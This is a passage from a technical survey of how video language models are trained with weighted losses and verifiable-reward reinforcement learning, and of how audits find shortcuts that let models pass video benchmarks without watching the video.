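Without weighting, long captions would supply nearly all of the training loss, because a caption can run to 4,000 tokens while the answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token. Clark and colleagues multiply the loss on each caption token by 0.1 and on each token of most other answers by 4/√n, where n is the length of the answer in tokens. A 4,000-token caption then counts 100 times as much as a one-token answer, instead of 4,000 times. When they removed the weighting, accuracy on questions fell by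 0.8 points and caption quality rose by 0.5.

Li, Zhu and colleagues instead took 2.27 million captions and questions from six existing academic datasets and had Qwen3-VL, the open-weight model described in the last section, expand the short answers. An answer such as "B" became a few sentences on what happens in the video and why B is right. The same model then checked each new answer against the original and discarded any that contradicted it. This check could still miss invented details that did not conflict with the original answer.

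Training on the expanded answers instead of the originals raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 45.7 to 51.4. About two of those 5.7 points came from QVHighlights, a test of finding the moments in a video that match a sentence, where the score rose from 29.5 to 58.4. The score on one test of expert knowledge fell slightly. Two more datasets from the same work contain 116,000 examples about long videos and 617,000 that teach the model when to speak up during a live video. The long-video examples raised the average by another 1.5 points.

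*VideoChat3* is "fully open" in the sense that anyone can download everything. Its sources include the LLaVA-Video data, which GPT-4o wrote, and captions by Google's Gemini, so it does not meet Clark and colleagues' stricter standard. Li, Zhu and colleagues list these scores:

| Model | Video-MME (general) | MotionBench (fine motion) | TempCompass (time) | QVHighlights (finding moments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
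| LLaVA-Video, 7 billion parameters | 63.3 | 54.2 | 66.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 69.3 | 58.6 | 70.8 | 58.7 |
| Molmo2, 4 billion | 69.6 | 61.6 | 72.8 | 58.7 |
| VideoChat3, 4 billion | 70.1 | 61.7 | 75.6 | 67.0 |

The three newer models score within a point of each other on the general test despite their very different training data. LLaVA-Video also uses an older language model, so its lower scores are not due to its data alone.

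### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Supervised training, as in the first two phases, pushes the model towards one given text. In reinforcement learning the model can reach the right answer in its own way. The usual method for video is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and a program gives each answer i a reward Rᵢ. The answer's advantage is its distance from the group average, measured in standard deviations:

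Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose the question is what the cook did after putting down the knife, with four options. Two of the eight answers pick "turned off the burner" and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The training program then moves the parameters in the direction

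Σᵢ Aᵢ × ∇ log p(oᵢ | q)

where p(oᵢ | q) is the probability the model gives to answer oᵢ to question q. This makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The full method also limits how much one step can gain by changing an answer's probability and penalises drifting too far from a reference model.

If all eight answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Tang, Yang and colleagues therefore removed questions that their model already solved reliably.

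The program usually checks only the final choice, but the update applies to the whole text, including any reasoning the model wrote first. A model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so training also reinforces bad reasoning that ends in the correct choice.

Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R1*, made an early attempt to apply this recipe to video. They started from Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model wrote out reasoning for 165,000 questions, and the small model first learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning on 260,000 questions followed, though only 116,000 of these were about videos. The rest were about charts, diagrams, geometry and other still images, because hard video questions were scarce. The table gives accuracy with 16 frames per video, along with two versions that left out part of the method:

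| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement | Full training, no images | Full training, no frame-order bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space) | 27.7 | 31.8 | 34.6 | 32.3 | 32.7 |
| Video-MMMU (lectures) | 47.8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| MMVU (expert knowledge) | 59.2 | 61.3 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 62.1 |
| MVBench (general) | 57.4 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| TempCompass (time) | 72.2 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
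| Video-MME (general) | 53.1 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 54.5 |
| Average | 52.9 | 53.7 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 55.0 |

Training by imitation alone helped little, and reinforcement learning added about three points on average. Leaving images out of the training lowered scores more than leaving out the bonus for using frame order, so much of what the model learned was probably general reasoning about pictures. On TempCompass, the test most directly about time, the finished model scored 0.4 points higher than the starting model. Training for ten times as many steps added less than half a point on average. These results are from early 2025, and much better models exist now.

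Developers have since extended the approach to open-ended questions, which have no letter to check. Tang, Yang and colleagues score verifiable answers with fixed rules, and other answers against a rubric or by their agreement with a stronger model. They applied reinforcement learning last, after the model had learned from several stronger models and had been trained separately not to repeat itself endlessly. Their largest model can answer directly or reason first. Reasoning first gave higher scores on 15 of 17 general tests with sound, with the biggest gain on a science test, from 57.8% to 69.4%. However, on a benchmark described in a later section, reasoning step by step can lower scores when there are no subtitles.

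### Rewarding reasoning that depends on frame order

A model can earn a reward for answering "turned off the burner" just by noticing an unlit burner in the last frame. To encourage the model to follow events, Feng and colleagues also had it answer each video question with the frames shuffled. If the share of correct answers was at least as high with ordered frames as with shuffled frames, they added 0.3 to the reward for each correct answer with ordered frames.

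In most cases, however, the formula for the advantage cancels the bonus. In the kitchen example, the bonus raises the reward for the two right answers from 1 to 1.3. The mean becomes 0.325 and the standard deviation 0.563, so the advantage is 0.975/0.563 = +1.73, the same as without the bonus. The bonus can affect training only where other parts of the reward differ within the group, such as the rewards for format and length or partial credit for a free-form answer. The bonus is also given for ties, so it can reward answers to questions that don't depend on order. Removing it lowered the average by 1.9 points, but some of that may be chance variation between training runs.

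Feng and colleagues also had a larger model judge whether answers to questions about time used temporal reasoning. It found such reasoning in 75.0% of answers with the bonus and 60.2% without it. However, a model can write about the order of events without using that order to reach its answer.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models*, changed both the reward and the formula. Their method, temporal global policy optimisation or TGPO, has the model answer once with shuffled frames and subtracts the reward for that answer, r(ŷ), from the reward for each answer y to the ordered video:

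r_T(y) = r(y) − r(ŷ)

Within one group this would change nothing, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the advantages as they were. So they compute the mean and standard deviation over all the questions in the batch. Suppose a batch has two questions with four answers each. One asks whether the cook put down the knife before turning off the burner. Two answers are right, and the answer from shuffled frames is wrong. The other asks the colour of the fruit bowl. Three answers are right, and so is the one from shuffled frames. The advantages come out like this:

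| Answer | Ordinary GRPO | TGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events, right | +1.00 | +1.46 |
| Order of events, wrong | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| Colour of the bowl, right | +0.58 | −0.21 |
| Colour of the bowl, wrong | −1.73 | −1.88 |

Training now reinforces the correct answer about order most strongly. It also makes the correct answer about colour slightly less likely, a side effect of discouraging answers that don't require knowing the order.

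Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about egocentric video, which is video from a camera that a person wears. They then tested it on five other collections of such videos:

| Test | Original model, told to reason | GRPO | TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.4 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| EgoPlan | 22.2 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| EgoPlan 2 | 23.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
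| VLM4D | 37.1 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| EgoTempo | 31.6 | 40.0 | 45.2 |

TGPO beat ordinary GRPO on every test, by 3.3 points on average, while GRPO had added about 14. Part of GRPO's gain may only recover accuracy lost when the model was told to reason. In a separate comparison on EgoPlan, Xu and colleagues list the original model at 32.9, so the instruction to reason seems to have lowered its score by about ten points before training. The scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show directly whether the trained model relies more on the order of frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2025, scored 64.6 on VLM4D.

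Other teams have also used this idea. One of the four rewards in *Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) is for doing at least as well on ordered frames as on shuffled ones. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which the comparison answer comes from the video played backwards.

### Turning questions into expressions a program can check

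Checkable questions about space and time are hard to write by hand in large numbers. In *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams*, Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues at Toyota (2026) generate them by writing each one as a formal expression, in a language that combines patterns over sequences with rules about regions in space. The expression [car][car] matches two consecutive frames that each contain a car, possibly different cars, while ∃x ← [car]. xx matches only if the same car appears in both. Other expressions can require that a car's bounding box, the rectangle around it, overlaps that of a bus for two frames.

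A matching program runs the expression over a log of labelled objects and returns the frames that satisfy it. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the labels are correct. Anderson and colleagues produced more than 27,000 examples from 15 question templates and driving recordings in one public dataset.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on these and scored it by frame-level F1. If the correct frames are 3 to 6 and the model answers 4 to 8, three of its five frames are correct (precision 0.6) and it finds three of the four correct frames (recall 0.75), so F1 is 0.67.

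| Model | Frame-level F1, % | Exactly the right frames, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.5 | 25.0 |
| After supervised training | 80.4 | 56.6 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 87.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) | 84.8 | 35.0 |

Supervised training produced most of the gain. The reinforcement stage used PPO, an earlier algorithm related to GRPO, with rewards for the right frames, the right format and an explanation close to the correct one. This stage helped most on the longest sequences (16 frames), where F1 rose from 65.7% to 82.7%.

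However, the model receives only a text log, with a label and coordinates for every object, and no video. The experiment therefore tests reasoning about positions and times when perception is already done. Anderson and colleagues suggest that better reasoning over text would also help video language models, citing earlier work in which training on text alone improved these models' understanding of time. They did not test this on a model that processes frames.

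### How far the gains carry over

The Toyota result is the narrowest, since the test questions came from the same driving data and were of the same five kinds as the training questions. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their model still generalises less well than GPT-4.1, especially on questions that require following an object over time. Xu and colleagues' gains carried over to new collections of video, but always in the same format and from the same kind of camera. *ChronoVision* (2026), whose tasks include putting shuffled frames back in order, reports that a reinforcement learning stage added 3.2% on tests like the training data and nearly as much, 2.8%, on unfamiliar ones.

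It can also go badly wrong. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, trained four open models with GRPO on questions from CLEVRER, the simulated collisions described in the first section, and tested them on real videos as well. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL:

| Training | CLEVRER, % | Everyday videos (NExT-QA, temporal), % | Mixed real videos (MVBench subset), % |
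|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| CLEVRER only | 41.9 | 44.0 | 36.9 |
| CLEVRER and real-video questions | 46.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Training on collisions alone raised accuracy on collision questions by 4.8 points, which could be chance with 105 test questions, and lowered accuracy on real videos by about 25 points. On one task, about the order in which characters appear, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 11.8%. The effect on real videos varied by model. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL improved on both sets of real videos, and Google's Gemma 3 gained 22 points on the MVBench subset. Adding real-video questions to the training prevented most of the loss. But those questions all came from the NExT-QA training set, so only the MVBench column shows how the resulting model does on unfamiliar real videos.

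Some of the gain on collisions did not depend on the video. With no frames, the 8-billion-parameter model still improved from 17.1% to 27.6%, so it had learned something about the questions or the answer format. The rewards in the first experiments were also flawed. Many CLEVRER questions have several right options, but the conversion program kept only the last one as the target, so training penalised some right answers. In a set of 300 test questions converted this way, the target was option D 52% of the time. A model could have learned to favour late options and carried that bias over to real videos, which may explain part of the collapse.

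Sadhu and Cooper then ran a better-controlled experiment with the same model, using only questions with one right answer and three training runs per method. On new collision questions, the model scored 60.7% before this training, 67.4% after GRPO, and 71.3% after supervised training on the same questions GRPO used. Feng and colleagues had concluded that reinforcement learning works better than supervised training, but the models they compared differed in both training data and amount of training, and their supervised model was trained to imitate long reasoning rather than give short answers.

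On real videos, the GRPO models trailed the supervised ones by 7.9 points on NExT-QA and 4.1 on the MVBench subset. Most of that gap came from answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read, which made up about one in ten answers on NExT-QA. Among questions where both methods gave readable answers, the difference was less than a point in either direction.

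## How can a model score well without watching the video?

After training on simulated collisions, one of Sadhu and Cooper's models did better on collision questions even when it was given no video frames. It had learned a shortcut, a way to answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

The oldest check for shortcuts is the blind test, in which a model answers without the video, as in the NExT-QA example in the first section. Another is to show the model a single frame. In 2022, Buch and colleagues found that one well-chosen frame was enough to answer many questions from the benchmarks of the time.

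Such checks usually covered one kind of shortcut on a few benchmarks. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) ran the same set of checks on 115 benchmarks. It counted 605 video benchmarks released in five years, 342 of them with public data, and kept those with English multiple-choice questions that need no sound. It drew 300 questions from each, or all of them if there were fewer.

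### Five levels of attack

In the audit, an attacker is a model or program that tries to answer without some of what the benchmark supposedly requires. Each level keeps the attackers from the rows above it and adds new ones with more information:

| Level | What the new attackers receive | Who or what attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options alone | A program that always picks the most common answer position; Claude Opus 5 |
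| Text | The question and the options | Claude Opus 5; Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Pool | Other questions from the test, with their answers | A program that copies the answer of a near-identical question; a language model given the eight most similar questions; a simple classifier |
| Frame | The middle frame, or captions of 32 frames | Gemini 3.5 Flash (frame); Claude Opus 5 (captions) |
| Order | 32 frames in random order, or 32 from one tenth of the video | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters |

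Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are proprietary 2026 models from Anthropic and Google. A small model wrote the captions, describing each frame in one short sentence without access to the question or the other frames.

Some shortcuts are easy to spot. One question in the benchmark MMR-V asks for a suitable title for a video and offers eleven options. Ten are generic phrases about ratings, technology or office life, and one names an episode of the series *Black Mirror*. Both blind models correctly picked the episode. In TimeScope, a one-hour video and a three-minute video have the same question about what a girl does after getting coffee, with the same six options and answer, so the copying program correctly answers whichever comes second.

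A NExT-QA question asks why a blade stopped moving. The captions describe a man with a small drone and never mention the baby, lady or girl who appear in three of the wrong options. That was enough for Claude Opus 5 to pick "the man stopped it". When given only a single frame, it had chosen "no battery".

### When a benchmark breaks

Let c be chance. The exploitability of a benchmark at level ℓ is the largest margin over chance that any attacker up to that level achieves:

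ε_ℓ = max over attackers a of accuracy(a) − c

Let s* be the reference accuracy, which is the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the question and 32 frames. A benchmark breaks at the first level where

ε_ℓ ≥ s* − c − 5 points

Since c appears on both sides, the best attacker either scores within five points of the model that received the video or beats it. Five points is about the sampling error of a score on 300 questions.

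In ExAct, a benchmark about expert feedback on physical skills, the wording of the options can give away the answer. One question asks which comment correctly assesses a basketball shot. The four wrong options refer to "the player" and give a reason for the advice, while the correct one refers to "the participant" and gives no reason. Such differences arise easily when the right and wrong options come from different writers.

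The attacker, Claude Opus 5, saw only the answer options, without the question or the video, and picked the right one on 240 of 300 items. Its accuracy is 80% and chance is 20%, so ε is 60 points. The reference model scored lower, at about 69%, even though it had both the question and the video. Its score puts the threshold at 69 − 20 − 5 = 44 points.

The rule can count a benchmark as broken when the reference model can't answer the questions either. On LongTimeScope, chance is 17%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 16% with 32 frames and 19% with 128. Even the higher score gives a threshold of 19 − 17 − 5 = −3 points, which random guessing passes. The benchmark therefore counts as broken on its options alone. Yet Claude Opus 5 rose from 28% to 45% when given 600 frames instead of 32, so the answers do depend on the video. Some option-level breaks like this one reflect hard questions more than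 leaky ones.

### What the audit found

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 break before any attacker receives a frame, and 38 survive every level. Song and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by the ability that most of their questions require:

| First level at which the benchmark breaks | Perception | Reasoning and knowledge | Space and physics | Time | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
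| Text | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Pool | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Frame | 17 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| Order | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| None | 13 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 32 | 20 | 18 | 115 |

The temporal benchmarks split sharply. Ten of the 18 survive everything, while six break on the options alone.

**Options and text.** With only the answer options as input, accuracy was significantly above chance on 78 benchmarks. Some of the causes are simple, such as the answer to all 1,826 yes-or-no questions in the VF-Eval benchmark being yes. When the question was added but the video was still withheld, the best score was 71 points above chance. The order of the options can also change a model's answer, even when it has the video. When Song and colleagues reshuffled the options eight times for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, its answer changed at least once on 37% of the questions in the median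 benchmark.

A single frame helped surprisingly little, beating the blind models by a median of 3.3 points. Captions did better, coming within five points of the reference on 23 of the 78 benchmarks with complete results at this level, compared with 8 for a single frame. Calling captions a shortcut is debatable, because 32 captions in order still convey a good deal about what happened and when. A benchmark where captions come this close to the reference doesn't require much visual detail, but it may still require following events.

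**Order.** Of the benchmarks that reached the last level, 51 have complete results. On these, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled and 78% when they saw only a tenth of the video. Most of these benchmarks weren't designed to test order. Of the 15 benchmarks whose designers claim to test temporal reasoning, models kept over 90% of their accuracy on six, but nearly all of those six had already broken at an earlier level. Seven of the 15 reached the last level, and models lost at least a quarter of their accuracy on six of them. On TVBench, a temporal benchmark, shuffling cut accuracy from 63% to about 30%, slightly below chance.

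Song and colleagues therefore recounted, using only the attacks that fit each benchmark's purpose. They applied the order attacks only to temporal benchmarks and dropped the blind test for benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where a model may legitimately know the answer without the video. The number of benchmarks that survived rose from 38 to 53, and the number that failed before the model saw any frames fell from 35 to 29.

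**Release date.** Newer benchmarks break earlier. Of the 26 released through 2024, 5 (19%) break before any frame is shown, compared with 30 of the 89 (34%) released in 2025 and 2026. With so few older benchmarks, this gap could be chance. The contrast is sharper at the text and pool levels, which break 1 of the 26 older benchmarks and 17 of the 89 newer ones. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write or polish many of the questions, leave hints in the wording, but they did not test this.

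The number of benchmarks that survive depends a lot on the five-point tolerance. It rises to 45 at three points and falls to 19 at eight. It also depends on the reference model, since Claude Opus 5 is stronger than Gemini 3.5 Flash and some attackers may have won for that reason. With Claude Opus 5 as the reference, 48 benchmarks survive and 31 break before any frame is shown. Newer benchmarks break this way more often under all these settings.

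### More frames or sharper frames

A developer with a fixed token budget has to choose between more frames and sharper ones. Song and colleagues tested both on benchmarks that had passed the pool level, again with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They first varied the resolution of 32 frames from 168 pixels on the short side up to the stored resolution, then varied the rate of small frames from one every four seconds to two per second. Of the 57 benchmarks with both tests, sharper frames helped clearly more on 11 and denser frames on 3. The two gains differed by less than five points on the rest. Sharper frames helped with slides, endoscopy and visual glitches in generated video, while denser frames helped with brief events.

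The median gains were small: 3.0 points for sharpness and 2.1 for density. The comparison slightly favors sharpness because Song and colleagues took the best score across resolutions but only the score at the highest frame rate. The best of several noisy scores would usually look like a gain even if resolution made no difference.

With long videos, more frames often help. On 18 of the 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, Claude Opus 5 gained five points or more when given up to 600 frames instead of 32. Its score on LVBench, for example, rose from 57% to 75%. On HourVideo, it stayed near 25%, compared with 20% for chance. That result alone doesn't show whether the questions need still more frames or the model couldn't use the ones it had.

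### Repeated questions

Near-duplicate questions make up at least half the items in 63 benchmarks. To measure how much variety is left, Song and colleagues took 200 items from each benchmark and compared every pair. The similarity K_ij of items i and j is the similarity of their videos multiplied by the similarity of their questions. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the effective size is

exp(−Σ λₖ log λₖ)

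For 200 unrelated items, every λ is 1/200 and the effective size is 200. For 200 copies of one item, the effective size is 1. The median benchmark had an effective size of 32, and 39 benchmarks had an effective size of 20 or less.

Repeated questions help a blind model only when the answers repeat too. On TimeScope, the best attacker with access to other items scored 82 points above chance. IntPhys 2, a test of physical plausibility, consists entirely of near-duplicate questions, yet a blind model scored 48.7% on it, where chance is 50%. Low variety still makes a score less informative, because 200 similar items reveal less about a model than 200 different ones.

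Benchmarks also overlap. A tenth of the items use a video that appears in another benchmark, and two tests of physical understanding, PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI, share 191 questions in the samples.

### What the remaining errors have in common

Song and colleagues then looked at the questions that models got wrong with 32 frames. Claude Opus 5 assigned a cause to each error based on the frames, the question, the right answer, and the model's wrong answer and reasoning. The researchers counted a cause only when two independent judgments agreed on it, and the judgments disagreed on about a fifth of the errors.

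Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered with what usually happens instead of what the video showed. This reliance on the language prior accounted for 49% of its classified errors on 67 benchmarks, ahead of spatial relations (16%) and fine-grained actions (9%). Among the abilities, fine-grained action was the most frequent problem on 27 of 76 benchmarks, spatial relations on 13, and temporal order and counting actions on 7 each. In the median benchmark, the two most frequent abilities accounted for 71% of these errors, so a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of weaknesses.

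These labels are a model's guesses about why another model failed, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. A blind model correctly answered 21% of the questions that the reference model got wrong with the video, and this result doesn't depend on the labels. On ten benchmarks, adding the video lowered the total score.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit's attackers received no speech, subtitles or music, so it can't show whether benchmarks for sound and picture have shortcuts of their own. It also covers no open-ended questions. Its exploitability figures are lower bounds, since a stronger model or a better attack could break some of the 38 survivors.

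A benchmark can also pass all five levels and still contain large shortcuts. VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about filmed rooms, passed because the attackers scored well below the reference model's 61%. But another team showed that a model can learn to answer many of its questions from the text.

### Removing questions that a text-only model can learn

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers try to exploit their own benchmark before releasing it. They split the test questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and have it answer the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it. Each question gets a bias score, which for a multiple-choice question is the probability the model gave to the right option. The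 procedure took about 36 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

They used Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters, which had no pictures or video at any point:

| Benchmark | Before this training | After it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms, video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (space, images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| Video-MME (general, video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
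| MMMU (university subjects, images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates, which leave patterns in the answers. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one. An ordinary blind test misses these patterns because the model hasn't been trained on the benchmark's questions. On MMMU, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the picture, presumably from general knowledge rather than patterns in the benchmark.

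Models can learn the patterns in a benchmark's question templates without access to the test itself. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates and trained LLaVA-Video, the 7-billion-parameter model from the last section, on them. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without. The improvement was therefore nearly as large without video.

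They then removed the most predictable questions with hand-written filters:

| LLaVA-Video after training | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Filtered version | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. The filters removed 54% of the benchmark, including 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but 2% of the easy ones, which changed its make-up. Training still raised the blind score from 20.3 to 32.0 on the questions that remained. The gap widened substantially only for the two models that started with the highest blind scores, and an automatic version of the filter widened it less.

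Song and colleagues filtered on a larger scale. Their attackers removed 76% of the distinct questions in the combined pool, and the 840 hardest remaining questions became a new test, which a later section covers. They acknowledge a further risk of filtering, that a test built by removing whatever one family of models can solve may be unfair to that family.

### Pairing videos that have opposite answers

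A designer can instead ask the same question about two videos whose answers differ. Suppose the knife ends up behind the fruit bowl in one version of the kitchen scene and in the sink in another. A blind model gives the same answer both times, so it gets at most one right. Goyal and colleagues used such pairs for still images in their 2017 benchmark VQA v2, and NaturalBench later did the same.

The audit supports the idea for video. On Vinoground, which contrasts pairs of short clips, a blind model scored 50.0%, the same as chance, while the reference model scored 82.2% with 32 frames. On NaturalBench-Video, the blind score was 50.7%, against 80.7% with frames. Both benchmarks pass every level of the audit. One NaturalBench-Video item plays a butterfly's emergence backwards and asks what transformation is occurring, so a model that assumes the usual order of events gets it wrong.

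Pairing videos keeps a model from guessing from the text, but not from answering from a single frame if that frame tells the two videos apart. On VidPair-Halluc, which pairs videos with controlled backgrounds, a model scored 41.3% with one frame and 42.7% with 32 frames, where chance is 33%. Good pairs also take a lot of work to find or edit, and collections of them tend to be narrow. By the measure above, 200 items from Vinoground amount to about 12 different ones. Stricter scoring gives credit only when a model answers every question in a group correctly, which lowers scores further.

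*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses video frames instead of text as the answer options. The model must choose the frames that come just before or just after a given action in a video. The wrong options are the same frames in reverse, a scrambled sequence, and frames from the wrong side of the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, scored over 40 points lower with these options than with text options on the same task. The change removes hints in the text, but it also makes the task harder, because telling a clip from its reversal is harder than matching a clip to a sentence. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the text options gave away the answer.

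### Open-ended answers and their graders

The most direct remedy is to remove the answer options. VideoEval-Pro, a 2025 benchmark for long videos, uses short open-ended answers because models can score well on multiple-choice questions by guessing, according to the summary in *VirtueBench* (2026). The audit tested the multiple-choice form of the same questions. Chance is 25%, a model without the video scored 35.3%, and the reference model scored 45.0% with 32 frames, so about half of the reference model's margin over chance was available without the video.

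Open-ended questions prevent a model from eliminating wrong options or spotting the odd one out, but it can still answer with what usually happens. On the open-ended version of NExT-QA, the model without video scored close to the best model with it. The open-ended format also doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere. When attackers could also look up questions from other benchmarks, their best margin over chance on VideoEval-Pro rose from 7 to 68 points, which suggests that many of its questions also appear in other tests. A model trained on those tests could have learned the answers, whether the questions are open-ended or multiple-choice.

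The grader of free-text answers, usually another language model, also makes mistakes. Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the grader rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. The measured score is

p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × w

With r = 10% and w = 5%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 56%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 47.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. The values of r and w can also differ between models, for instance if the grader is more likely to accept long answers, and then the ranking may be wrong.

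Graders wrongly rejecting answers is a particular problem with long videos. If the reference answer to "What did the cook do about the smoke?" is "turned off the burner", a grader that reads only text may reject "stopped chopping and went over to the stove", which is also true. *LongVQUBench* (2026) tests whether models notice flaws in video quality, using a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-5. It attributes lower scores on open-ended questions partly to varied phrasing and partial answers. So when a model's score falls after the answer options are removed, as Gemini 2.0 Flash's did on OmniVideoBench, losing the chance to guess from the options may explain only part of the fall.

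*CG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for long videos, tried to reduce such errors by letting its grader, GPT-4o, look at the video. GPT-4o first decides whether it can judge an answer from the text alone, and it receives frames only if it can't. Giving it frames every time would cost more and add errors, because GPT-4o sometimes described things the frames did not show. A grader that looks at frames is itself a video language model, so it can misread the same frame as the model it is grading.

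## Do models perceive order, motion and speed?

When two clips show the same people and objects in the same place but have opposite answers to the same question, a model can't determine the answer from the question or a single frame. It has to use what happens over time.

Researchers use such clips to test several abilities. A viewer of the kitchen video would need them to tell whether the oil went into the pan before the chopping began (order), whether the knife moves towards the fruit bowl or away from it (direction), whether the chopping gets faster or slower (speed), and how many cuts the cook made (counting repeated actions). A viewer who can tell a clip from its reverse will also notice when smoke sinks into the pan instead of rising from it.

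### How a paired test works

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, built 600 items, each with two clips and two questions. A pair about speed might look like this:

| Question | Clip A: chopping gets faster | Clip B: chopping gets slower |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chopping speed up? | Yes | No |
| Does the chopping slow down? | No | Yes |

A model that always answers yes gets two of an item's four answers right, or 50%. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore count an item as correct only if all four answers are right. Always answering yes then scores zero, and random guessing scores (½)⁴, or about 6.3%.

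Even on this stricter score, a model that forms a random impression of each clip and answers both questions in line with it would get both clips right a quarter of the time. A score of 20% on whole items therefore doesn't prove that a model perceives anything about time. It has to be read alongside the share of single answers that are correct, which would stay at 50% for a model guessing this way.

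Earlier tests used parts of this design. TempCompass (2024) makes its pairs by altering one video, for instance by reversing it or changing its speed. Vinoground (2024) uses the same questions for two clips, with answers that depend only on timing. TOMATO has about 1,400 questions on single videos, and TVBench uses tasks that depend on time, such as identifying the sequence of actions or the direction of movement. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that people outscored the best model by 57.3 points on TOMATO and 40 points on Vinoground.

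Scores on these tests have since risen. On TVBench, where chance is 33%, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 52.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored 62.6%. But published scores for one model, GPT-4o, range from 39.9% to 55.2%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Scores on paired clips

The clips in TimeBlind last 8.5 seconds on average. Li, Zhao and colleagues gave the models one frame per second:

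| | Single answers right, % | Whole items right, % |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 46.3 |
| Molmo2, 8 billion parameters | 68.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 66.9 | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 13.6 |
| Random answers | 50.0 | 6.3 |

The proprietary models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The human score partly reflects how the items were selected, because two reviewers had to approve each one, which removed questions that confuse people. The procedure was otherwise strict. Four people each gave one of the four answers to an item, so nobody could compare the two clips.

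GPT-5 uses the order of frames. Its score on whole items fell from 46.3% to 3.0% when the frames were shuffled, to 4.5% with a single frame and to 1.5% with no video. On most benchmarks shuffling lowers scores far less, and Song and colleagues found in their audit that models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy.

### Telling a clip from its reverse

Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, built AoTBench, which has three tasks. In the first, the model says whether a video plays forwards or backwards. In the second, it matches videos with captions. This task uses 2,000 videos that mean something different in reverse, such as wrapping a present, which becomes unwrapping it. The third contains 1,800 questions from existing benchmarks.

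To choose those questions, they ran three open models on each video forwards and in reverse, and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options. If p is the distribution for the ordinary video and p̃ the one for the reversed video, the score is

Σₖ pₖ × log(pₖ / p̃ₖ)
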